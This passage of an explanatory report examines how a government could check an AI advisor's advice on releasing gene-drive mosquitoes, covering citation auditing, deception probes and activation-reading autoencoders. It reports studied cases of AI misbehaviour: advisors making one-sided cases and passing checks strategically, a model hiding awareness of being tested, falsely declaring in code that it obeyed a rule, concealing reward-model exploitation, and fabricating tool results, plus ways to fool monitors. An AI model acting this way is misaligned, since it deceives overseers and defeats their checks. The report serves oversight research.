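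*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) audits what the three leading developers publish. It checks for five things: outside access to raw traces, readability, faithfulness, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitors, and how much reading the traces adds to monitoring the model's actions. Each appeared in at least one developer's reports, but no developer covered all five. Anthropic and OpenAI publish faithfulness tests that use different methods, while Google DeepMind reports readability but does not regularly report faithfulness. Since the choice of classifier alone can reverse a ranking, a government couldn't use these disclosures to decide which company's traces to trust more. They are more useful for tracking one company's models over time, if its method stays the same.

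### A sound argument without the deciding reason

Suppose the advisor's trace gives this case for releasing the mosquitoes this year. Malaria kills 4,000 people a year in the affected districts, and the release would prevent about half of those deaths. The chance that the gene drive spreads to another species is 10%, and the government has said it will accept any risk below 20%. An independent ecologist confirms all the figures. The advisor has also read an email in which the minister hopes for a release before the election, but the trace doesn't mention it.

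The government's staff ask the question 100 times with the email in the files and 100 times without it. They repeat it because a model's answers and explanations vary from run to run, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. With the email, the advisor recommends an immediate release 85 times. Without it, the advisor recommends an immediate release 55 times and waiting 18 months for the results of a trial on an island 45 times. The email therefore probably decided at least 30 of the 85 recommendations, or about 35%, even if none of the 85 traces mentions it.

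The minister can still conclude that the release meets the government's own standard, because that follows from figures that someone else has confirmed. This would be true even if a lobbyist had written the trace. The email also doesn't show that the release is a mistake, since the advisor favoured it slightly more than half the time without any encouragement.

But the minister can't conclude that an immediate release is the best option. The argument includes no comparison with waiting for the island trial, and confirming the figures would not reveal that omission. Readers can check a mathematical proof without considering its author's motives, because the proof contains everything they need. Practical advice depends on which considerations the author chose to include, so a reader who assumes that nothing important is missing is still relying on the trace as a report. The staff could reduce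 this dependence by asking for the best case for waiting, or by giving an ecologist the 45 traces in which the model recommended waiting.

The minister also can't assume that the advisor recommended the release because the risk of spread is low. To find out, the staff could change the risk in the files from 10% to 30% and ask again. If the advisor still recommends the release, the low risk it cited did not decide its answer, and the trace is a poor guide to what it would advise if the evidence changed.

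A strategic advisor with its own reasons for favoring the release could pass both comparisons by recommending it with or without the email and withdrawing its support at 30%. It could also make its case using only true statements. The ecologist's confirmation would still protect the government from false figures, provided the ecologist had checked the original studies and not just the advisor's account of them.

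## Checking the sources an AI cites

An advisor that cites sources gives the government something to check besides its reasoning. AI research agents search the web, read what they find and write long reports with links attached to their claims. Suppose one of them delivers a 40-page report on the mosquito release with 60 citations. The government's staff have five questions to answer. Do the sources exist? Do they support the claims? Are they reliable? Did they lead the advisor to its conclusion, or did it find them afterwards? What contrary evidence did it leave out? Software can check whether the sources exist with almost no human help, but the other questions take more judgement.

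### Sources that don't exist

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten AI systems had given in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, 5 to 18% of the links were dead. The researchers then looked for old copies of the dead pages in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. Between 3 and 13% of all links were dead and had no archived copy, so those pages had probably never existed, though the archive misses some real pages. In a second test, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare were dead, compared with 4.0% on mathematics.

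References to journal articles have similar problems. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* covers 2,736 references that the model gave for recommendations in orthopaedics. About 7% were fabricated, and only 49% were correct in every detail. A wrong page number is little reason to distrust the advice, since human authors often make such mistakes too. About one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Fabricated references are much rarer in those articles. An audit reposted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* found 4,046 among 97.1 million references, or one in 24,000, although the auditors didn't measure how many their software missed.

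Dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program that tests each link and looks it up in the archive. When GPT-5.1 used it to correct its own citations, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The program couldn't classify another 10 to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. Every research agent should probably have a tool like this. But once an AI repairs its own links, working links are no longer evidence that the rest of its report is good.

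### Sources that don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. A program matched each claim with its citation and opened the page, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
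|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Practically all of GPT-5.4's links worked, whether or not the page supported the claim, so a working link was almost no evidence of support (a likelihood ratio of about 1). When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A long list of sources is therefore a poor reason to trust a report.

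These figures may be too harsh, because the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge counted a claim as unsupported whenever it was uncertain. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reported that citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80% across the research agents it audited. Those numbers are rough, since its AI judge's verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators.

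Results in medicine are better, at least on well-established questions. Ekenci and Altan put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT in December 2024 and August 2026, and two urologists checked the sources by hand (*Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, 2026). The share of high-quality sources rose from 77.4% to 96.9%, but the share that fully supported the claims rose only from 80.1% to 86.4%. In 2026, another 11% of sources partially supported the claims and 2.6% didn't support them. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an earlier medical audit called SourceCheckup also found that answers with working links could still be unsupported.

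Human experts can be bad at this kind of checking. In *DeepFact*, Yukun Huang and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to judge claims from AI research reports. Working unaided, they were right about only 60.8% of the claims whose answers the researchers knew. The researchers then had an AI verifier use evidence to challenge the recorded verdicts, and asked experts to settle each dispute. After four rounds, accuracy was 90.9%. The government would probably do better to have software flag doubtful citations for an ecologist to judge than to give the ecologist the whole report to check.

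### Readers who trust the explanation

Many readers will never open the sources and will rely on the AI's account of them. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested how well that works. The study gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each. Half the claims were false, and other people had written them all to be hard to verify. Some participants saw only the claims. Others also got Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT verdict with an explanation, or both. A last group got two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

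Explanations and passages were about equally useful overall, with 74% and 73% of answers correct, against 59% for people with no help. Explanations were also much faster, at 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But the averages hide what happened when ChatGPT was wrong:

| What readers saw | Readers correct when ChatGPT was right | Readers correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
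|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 1.2 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.3 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 1.7 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 1.5 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 1.7 |

The ratios in the last column are calculated from the other two columns. Readers who saw only the explanation agreed with 87% of ChatGPT's right answers but also with 65% of its wrong ones, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. The passages worked better as a check, though no ratio in the table is high. On these figures, readers given explanations reach more correct answers than readers given passages only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. Nobody knows whether it is right that often on questions like the mosquito release.

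Each group had only 16 people, and the model was GPT-3.5, which made some obvious mistakes that readers caught. Today's models probably make fewer such mistakes, so their wrong explanations may be harder to spot. A later experiment with 208 crowdworkers, *Show me the evidence* (2026), was more favourable to explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that summarises the experiment, reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, and that participants often used the evidence to see through persuasive but misleading explanations. The two results may be compatible, because an AI's verdict can sway people even without an explanation.

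Cited evidence only helps people who look at it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which sources made people more confident in their answers. Those who verified the sources were better at telling when to rely on the AI, although they still relied on it too much. Other studies cited there found that people often don't open links, but engage more with evidence shown on the same page. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), once participants had checked the citations, they trusted answers with random citations no more than answers with none.

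### How many citations to check

Suppose the staff check ten citations at random and find no fault in any of them. The 95% upper limit on the share of bad citations in a very long list is still 26%, the same as the limit on errors after ten correct answers in a track record. For a list of 60, the limit is slightly lower, at 14 bad citations, or 23%. To be 95% confident that fewer than three of the 60 were bad, the staff would have to check 38 and find no fault.

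This assumes the checker never misses a bad citation. If the checker notices only 60% of bad citations, ten passes from a very long list are compatible with up to 43% of the list being bad.

A random sample also gives every citation the same chance of being checked, however important it is. If the recommendation depends on a single false figure, a sample of ten from 60 citations will miss it 83% of the time, and a strategic advisor needs only one such figure to mislead the staff. The staff should first list the claims that would change the recommendation if they were false, and check every source for them. They can then sample the rest to find out how careful the advisor was.

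### Sources that are wrong

A citation can pass both checks and still lead to a false conclusion if the source itself is wrong. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues gave research agents, including Gemini Deep Research, a single document that made a false conclusion look credible. None of the agents' reports endorsed the conclusion without the document, but an average of 54.7% did with it.

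In *DRNoise* (2026), agents had to piece together each correct answer from two sets of records that both pointed to it. The experimenters then added one plausible document that directly stated a different answer. The accuracy of an agent running on GPT-5.4 fell by 48 percentage points. Because experimenters planted the bad documents in both experiments, the results measure how agents react to such documents, not how often agents encounter them.

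Zhu and colleagues also found that other models consistently classified the planted documents as misleading, even though research agents adopted their conclusions. So a separate review of the most important sources is worthwhile, even if an AI does it. Software can look up a study's date and publisher, but someone who knows the subject has to decide whether a result from caged mosquitoes applies to a river delta, or whether a consultancy's report on the risk of spread deserves any weight.

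### Sources found after the answer

An advisor may settle on an answer first and look for sources afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful only if the source both supports the statement and helped to produce it. A source can support a statement without having helped to produce it, just as an argument can be sound without accurately reporting the model's reasoning.

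Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for post-rationalization by altering the sources. They had a small open model answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. Then they copied four words from its answer into a passage it hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. After the researchers added the four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

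On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15% of claims. On a set based on other web pages, it moved for only 3%. Three research agents built from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. Wallat and colleagues found a rate of 57% in an earlier version of the test with a different model, but they counted only answers in which the original statement reappeared. Neither result can be taken as the rate for current research agents, which are far more capable.

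A source that an AI finds after answering can still support its claim. Ekenci and Altan asked ChatGPT for references only after it had answered, and most of those references held up. But someone who looks for support will often find it whether or not the claim is true. Suppose 40 studies have tested a measure that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to show that it does. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Finding a favourable study is therefore at most 1/0.87, or 1.15, times as likely if the measure works as if it doesn't. If the AI had instead chosen one study before knowing its result, and that study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a favourable result would be 0.80/0.05, or 16, times as likely if the measure works as if it doesn't.

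The staff can test whether a source mattered by removing it from the files and asking the AI again, just as they could change the risk of spread to see whether the recommendation depended on it. Software can run this test for every important source.

### Accurate citations that mislead

Suppose researchers have tried the gene drive on caged mosquito populations in 20 studies. In eight, the population collapsed. In the other twelve, the mosquitoes evolved resistance and recovered. The advisor's report describes ten of these studies accurately and concludes that the drive worked in 80% of them:

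| Studies | Number | Population collapsed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited in the report | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Left out | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 20 | 8 | 40% |

Checking all ten citations would reveal nothing wrong, and the two failures among them make the report look balanced. But if the government required the drive to have worked in at least half of the trials before a release, the report would lead it to approve one that the full evidence doesn't justify.

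An honest agent can produce such a report. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early study that supports a claim leads an agent to search for similar ones, open more of them and stop before it finds any counterevidence. The researchers gave a public research agent documents for and against 36 debated claims, ranking either the supporting or the opposing ones first. Each document had a score from −1 (against) to 1 (for). After the agent had read two documents, their average score differed by 0.58 between the two rankings, even though the same documents were available in both.

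Xiao and colleagues then used the documents the agent had read to estimate the average score of all the available documents. Their method predicts every document's score and corrects the predictions using the agent's recorded chances of opening each one. It cut the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. Most of that gain came from considering the whole collection, since the uncorrected predictions had an error of 0.24. On questions from medical reviews, the full method reduced the error by only 9%, and the uncorrected predictions gave a larger error than using only the studies the agent had read. The method also requires somebody to compile a fixed list of documents.

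An easy first step is to ask the advisor for the opposite case. Venkit and colleagues asked research agents leading questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 55 to 95% of the answers gave only one side. GPT-5's agent could give one-sided answers in either direction, depending on how they framed the question. Asking why the government should *not* release the mosquitoes might therefore bring up some of the missing failures.

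An independent search is a stronger test. A librarian who hasn't seen the report could list every relevant study, using different databases and search terms, and an ecologist could read a few at random. In the example, five studies drawn from the full 20 would include at least one omitted failure 98% of the time, whereas reading all ten cited studies would never reveal one. The librarian's list would also show that the omissions all favour the release. An advisor choosing ten of the 20 studies at random would leave out ten failures and no successes only about once in 2,800 times. This pattern would therefore be good evidence of biased selection, but not of dishonesty, because a search for "successful population suppression" could have the same result.

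The search can't find unpublished failures, and a second AI agent may miss the same studies as the first. But the search draws on evidence that the advisor didn't choose, so even a strategic advisor can't pass just by citing sources accurately. It would have to cite the important failures and argue that they don't matter, and an ecologist could then assess that argument.

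## Looking for dishonesty inside the model

Most of the checks so far examine text the advisor wrote, and a strategic advisor can write whatever it expects to pass. It probably has less control over its activations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. If the advisor calculates a 30% risk that the gene drive will spread but reports 14%, someone who can read its activations might still find the 30% estimate.

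AI developers now look for such signs before they release a model. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, partly by having copies of the model translate its activations into English. It described the method and findings in May 2026. The government couldn't do this itself with most commercial advisors, because only whoever runs a model can record its activations. It would have to rely on the developer or an outside evaluator given access by the developer.

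### Probes trained on known lies

The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that detects one property. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes for deception on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They took about 200 short factual statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and presented each as the model's own words twice, once with instructions to pretend to be an honest person and once with instructions to pretend to be a deceptive one. Since the statement was the same both times, any difference in the activations had to come from the instructions.

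The researchers recorded the activations at one layer of the network and averaged them over the statement. They left out the last five tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so that the probe couldn't simply learn whether the finished statement was true. If h is the averaged activation, the probe computes

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that p is close to 1 under the deceptive instructions and close to 0 under the honest ones. For a new answer, p is a deception score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm.

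Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who introduced this kind of probe in 2025, reported AUCs above 0.96 in tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. When Natarajan and colleagues used the same method on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers, the average AUC was 0.689.

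They then varied the recipe. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the differences in performance, while the choice of layer and the choice of facts accounted for less than 3% each. So they wrote 57 pairs of instructions, some of them about particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. The table shows what the resulting probes would be worth if an auditor set the alarm so that 5% of honest answers triggered it:

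| Probe | AUC | Lies caught | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 | 17% | 1.1 |
| Best single pair of instructions | 0.721 | 21% | 1.2 |
| Best pair for each kind of deception | 0.797 | 32% | 1.4 |
| 2025 tests on insider trading and underperformance | 0.96 | 80% | 4.7 |
| Trained on the same kind of deception as in the test | 0.993 | 97% | 28 |

The last two columns are approximate because they are derived from the AUC by assuming that the scores of honest and deceptive answers form bell curves of equal width. The figure of 0.797 is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each set after seeing the results. Their experiments with synthetic data suggest that an auditor who knew in advance what kind of deception to expect could get close to it.

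The bottom row, which covers nine of the ten sets, shows that the activations did contain the information. A probe could find it when trained on labelled examples of the same kind of deception, but much less often when trained only on pretended dishonesty about whales. In one set, models under pressure contradicted facts they had stated correctly elsewhere. The standard probe's AUC there was 0.374, so it usually gave the lies lower scores than the honest answers. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUC to 0.697. In a persuasion game where the prompt openly told the model to lie, the standard probe's AUC was 0.984.

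Probes also raise false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which deception probes flagged fiction and role-play, perhaps because the probes had learned to distinguish recalling facts from inventing things. An honest report on the mosquito release would have to describe outbreaks and ecological accidents that haven't happened, so a probe might flag it too.

### Looking for truth without labels

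In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to avoid the need for labelled examples altogether. They turned each question into a pair of opposite statements, x⁺ and x⁻, and searched the activations for a direction along which the two behaved like a truth and a falsehood. The search minimised

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

where p is the probability that the probe assigns to a statement. The first term is the negation rule from the tests of forecasters, under which the two probabilities must add up to 1. The second term penalises the easy way of satisfying that rule, which is to give both statements 50%. Nobody has to tell the probe which statements are true, so in principle the method could work on questions that no human can answer.

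However, truth isn't the only property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair. If a passage makes a character's opinions clear, the character would also agree with exactly one statement in each pair. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy the rule. When they added one of two random words to each question, the method could sort the questions by that word instead of by their answers. A probe that found the majority opinion about gene drives would look just as consistent as one that found the truth, and the government would have no labelled answers to tell them apart.

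Labels don't remove this problem entirely. Natarajan and colleagues cite a study of probes that other researchers had trained on true and false statements. The probes misclassified the same statements once they were negated.

### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only what its maker thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that instead produces open-ended descriptions of a model's activations. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from that text alone. If the estimate is close to the original, the text must have carried a good deal of information about the activation.

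Unmodified copies can't do this, because a model never normally receives one of its own activations as though it were a word. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and guess what a language model would be attending to at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to write that guess from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the guess. After that, they dropped the guesses and trained both copies on the rebuilding error alone:

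L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the text the verbaliser wrote about it, and AR(z) is the activation the reconstructor built from z. Training rewards the verbaliser more for texts that lead to a smaller error, and updates the reconstructor's weights to reduce the error on those texts. A further penalty keeps the verbaliser's language close to its style after the warm start.

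The usual score is the share of variance recovered:

1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, the autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20 to 40% of what guessing the average would produce.

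Neither formula requires the text to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their scores went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the finished version's texts carried hidden information in odd wording by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that they depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

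Another tool, the activation oracle, answers specific questions about an activation. Its makers train it on cases with known answers, for example by giving a model secret instructions and then asking the oracle about them. An auditor could ask it whether the advisor believes its own figure for the risk of spread. But the oracle can build a plausible answer from the question itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by ten percentage points in either direction. One oracle, asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up story about a memorable brand name. A verbaliser gets no such cue, so an unprompted mention of deception from it is better evidence than an oracle answering yes when asked about deception.

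### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Earlier checks, such as asking the mosquito question 100 times with the minister's email and 100 times without it, are informative only if the advisor behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one, and counted the model as aware of the test if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Another model graded the descriptions, and its grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

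In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Claude did not blackmail the engineer or write anything about a test, but the verbaliser's text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports similar signs of suspicion in 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never mentioned suspicion in that test. It reports them on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to the use of their data. The method flagged two of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

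Nobody can observe what Claude believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it. Signs that Claude was aware of being tested became more common when they pushed its activations in a direction associated with testing, and less common when they pushed the other way. Rewriting test questions to sound like ordinary requests never increased these signs and often reduced them. This is good evidence that the method detects something related to testing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply that what it detects need not be a belief. An activation that registered only artificial wording or a benchmark's format would have responded to all these changes as a belief would.

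The percentages are hard to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time, and that counting a response as aware after one hit in 50 sampled tokens was an arbitrary choice. If the signs were present in only 1% of a response's tokens, a random sample of 50 would miss them about 60% of the time. Something like this probably happened in the blackmail test, where Claude openly mentioned being tested more often than the autoencoder detected it.

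Describing every token would take a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each one. A 40-page report on the mosquito release might contain 20,000 tokens, which would need ten million tokens of description. The researchers consider anything beyond about ten thousand tokens impractical, so an auditor has to sample tokens or guess where in the report a lie is likely to be.

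Comparing rates would be more useful to the government than judging any single response. If signs of awareness were much more common in its staff's 200 test runs than in the advisor's everyday work, the staff should doubt that the test results apply to the real decision.

### Tracing faults to their cause

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the verbaliser's texts referred to a Russian speaker long before Claude wrote any Russian, and before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious hint in the message. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" made no difference. In five conversations, each involving a different language, the texts kept mentioning the language Claude later switched to and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question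 translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

Here the autoencoder suggested a cause and the training data confirmed it, so nobody had to rely on the verbaliser's text alone. Another case shows how an auditor could be misled without that confirmation. The researchers gave Claude an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. At that point in the response, the verbaliser's texts included references to deception. An auditor who searched for that word might have concluded that Claude was lying, though its answer was correct. A different technique, which traces how parts of the network influence each other, showed that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had relied more on that than on the tool's result.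 Because the references to deception appeared only at the answer itself, the researchers read them as Claude registering the mismatch rather than planning to mislead.

A less innocent example came from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Its instructions for a programming task ruled out macros, but the model used one anyway and added a line to the code declaring that it had not. The verbaliser's texts described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, although nothing in Claude's written output mentioned a grader. The code alone proved that the declaration was false, but the texts added a possible motive, which would help to distinguish an attempt to cheat from a careless mistake.

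### A model with a planted secret

To test whether the autoencoder could reveal a hidden motive, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately corrupted. It had been trained on fake documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 errors supposedly made by reward models, the programs that score an AI's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, for example, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal this. An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then audited the model. It succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in its scoring, the common cause of all its odd habits.

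The auditor won 12 to 15% of the time when it had the autoencoder but no access to the training data. With other tools for reading activations, it won less than 3% of the time. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found that the verbaliser's texts mentioned known biases of reward models. The verbaliser began as a copy of the corrupted model, and the text used to train the autoencoder contained none of the fake documents, so this knowledge must have come from the corrupted model.

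The improvement is large, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. Even if it never accused an innocent model, a clean audit would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.85, or 1.18, and would raise the government's confidence that an advisor has no such motive from 80% to about 82%. Finding a hidden motive, however, would be a very good reason to reject the advice. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that researchers can use such tools to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

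The researchers also had help that an ordinary auditor would lack. They read activations from just before the model's midpoint because an earlier study had located the relevant information there. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed some of the model's odd habits but never their common cause. When the auditor could search the documents from the model's initial training, it usually found the fake study without the autoencoder.

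### Invented details

Some of what the verbaliser writes is false. When Claude was completing a couplet about a rabbit, one of the texts quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the conversation. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and that statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. They therefore recommend reading the texts for themes and confirming anything important by another method. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the rebuilding score improved.

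An auditor can check an invented quotation against the conversation but has nothing to check an invented motive against. The researchers measured reliability only for the verbaliser's statements about the text, so applying those figures to its statements about the model's plans assumes that it is about as accurate on both.

There is better evidence that some of the descriptions correspond to something the model uses. At the end of the couplet's first line, the verbaliser's text mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to refer to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This kind of experiment tests whether the planned word affects the outcome. A similar test for a general intention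 to mislead the government would be much harder to design, because nobody could say in advance exactly which words should change.

### What a good rebuilding score proves

Several critics of the method have focused on its score. Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. For example, a text might state that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right activation. If so, replacing the second with a false account of the model's purpose would hardly change the score.

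*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a more general version of this. If the verbaliser swapped the words "safe" and "dangerous" everywhere, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation, the score would be the same, but a reader would understand the opposite of what was meant. So even a perfect score cannot guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the text.

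Whether readers do learn it is an empirical question, which Denamganaï tested on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with about 95 conversations each. For every conversation, a program wrote a true account and several false ones that differed from it in one or two details. An AI judge then ranked them using either the verbaliser's text or the conversation itself. On a scale where 0% is no better than using text from the wrong conversation and 100% is a perfect ranking, the results were:

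| What the judge read | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 92–100% |
| Verbaliser's text, Gemma | about 25% |
| An activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| Verbaliser's text, Qwen | 12% |

Readers of the Qwen texts were much better at working out which conversation a text was about, scoring 58 to 74%, so the texts convey the subject quite well but the details badly. A government needs the details if it wants to know whether its advisor really believes a risk is 14% or 30%. The autoencoders for the largest models may be better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did best of their three on four of five tests, though differences between the models make that comparison uncertain.

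Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examined individual statements from an autoencoder for the same Qwen model. The rebuilt activations scored 0.84 on a scale from chance (0) to perfect (1). Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only about 2% of the replacements noticeably lowered the score. The true share is probably higher, since a related control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But even if the main test had the same miss rate, the corrected share would be less than a tenth, so most of the specific claims could have been false without noticeably affecting the score.

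Someone could also exploit the score deliberately. Dingeto had a program edit the verbaliser's texts to contain lies but still score as well as possible, which removed about 87% of the penalty the lies would otherwise have incurred. The proposed remedy is to train the advisor itself to keep certain facts easy for a probe to read. In a very small model trained this way, a probe could still distinguish the lies from true statements, with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on an ordinary version did no better than guessing. Someone would have to choose the facts in advance, but that seems feasible for a gene drive, where the estimated risk of spread would be near the top of the list.

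### Telling why the model answered as it did

An auditor can learn facts about a conversation by reading it, so autoencoders would be most useful for facts about the model that no transcript contains, such as whether the minister's email changed the recommendation. Denamganaï tested this with hints in multiple-choice questions, and asked again without the hint to find out whether it had caused the answer. A probe could detect the hint's influence from the activations. The verbaliser's texts never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could recover little of what the probe had found.

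Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built a similar test for another small model, Qwen3-8B. After an early stage, neither longer training nor a better design improved the autoencoder's results on this test. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against that, at least for the two models in Denamganaï's study. It seems more likely that some models' activations do contain this information, but training does little to reward the verbaliser for reporting it.

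Mossing, who works at Anthropic, also helped to develop the original method. He and Bazzani are more optimistic about other uses. In one test, the model had to look something up with a broken tool, and sometimes invented a result without admitting it. The verbaliser's texts for the invented passage could include phrases such as "mock license records". If this worked reliably on commercial research agents, it could flag a fabricated study in the mosquito report before anyone looked for the source. The results varied too much between training runs for Bazzani and Mossing to use the test to compare versions of the verbaliser.

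They also reduced the number of false statements. For the last 50 rounds of training, a second model checked the verbaliser's claims against the text, rewarding those it could confirm and penalising those it could refute. Doing this throughout training had made the verbaliser's statements vague and evasive. The improvement applies to claims that such a model can check, and how far it extends to claims about motives is unclear.

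Bazzani and Mossing also found a practical reason to distrust the rebuilding score. Results on all of their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but some then got worse while the score kept rising. A developer that trained its autoencoder for as long as the score improved might therefore end up with a less useful one.

### Testing a lie detector on the wrong lies

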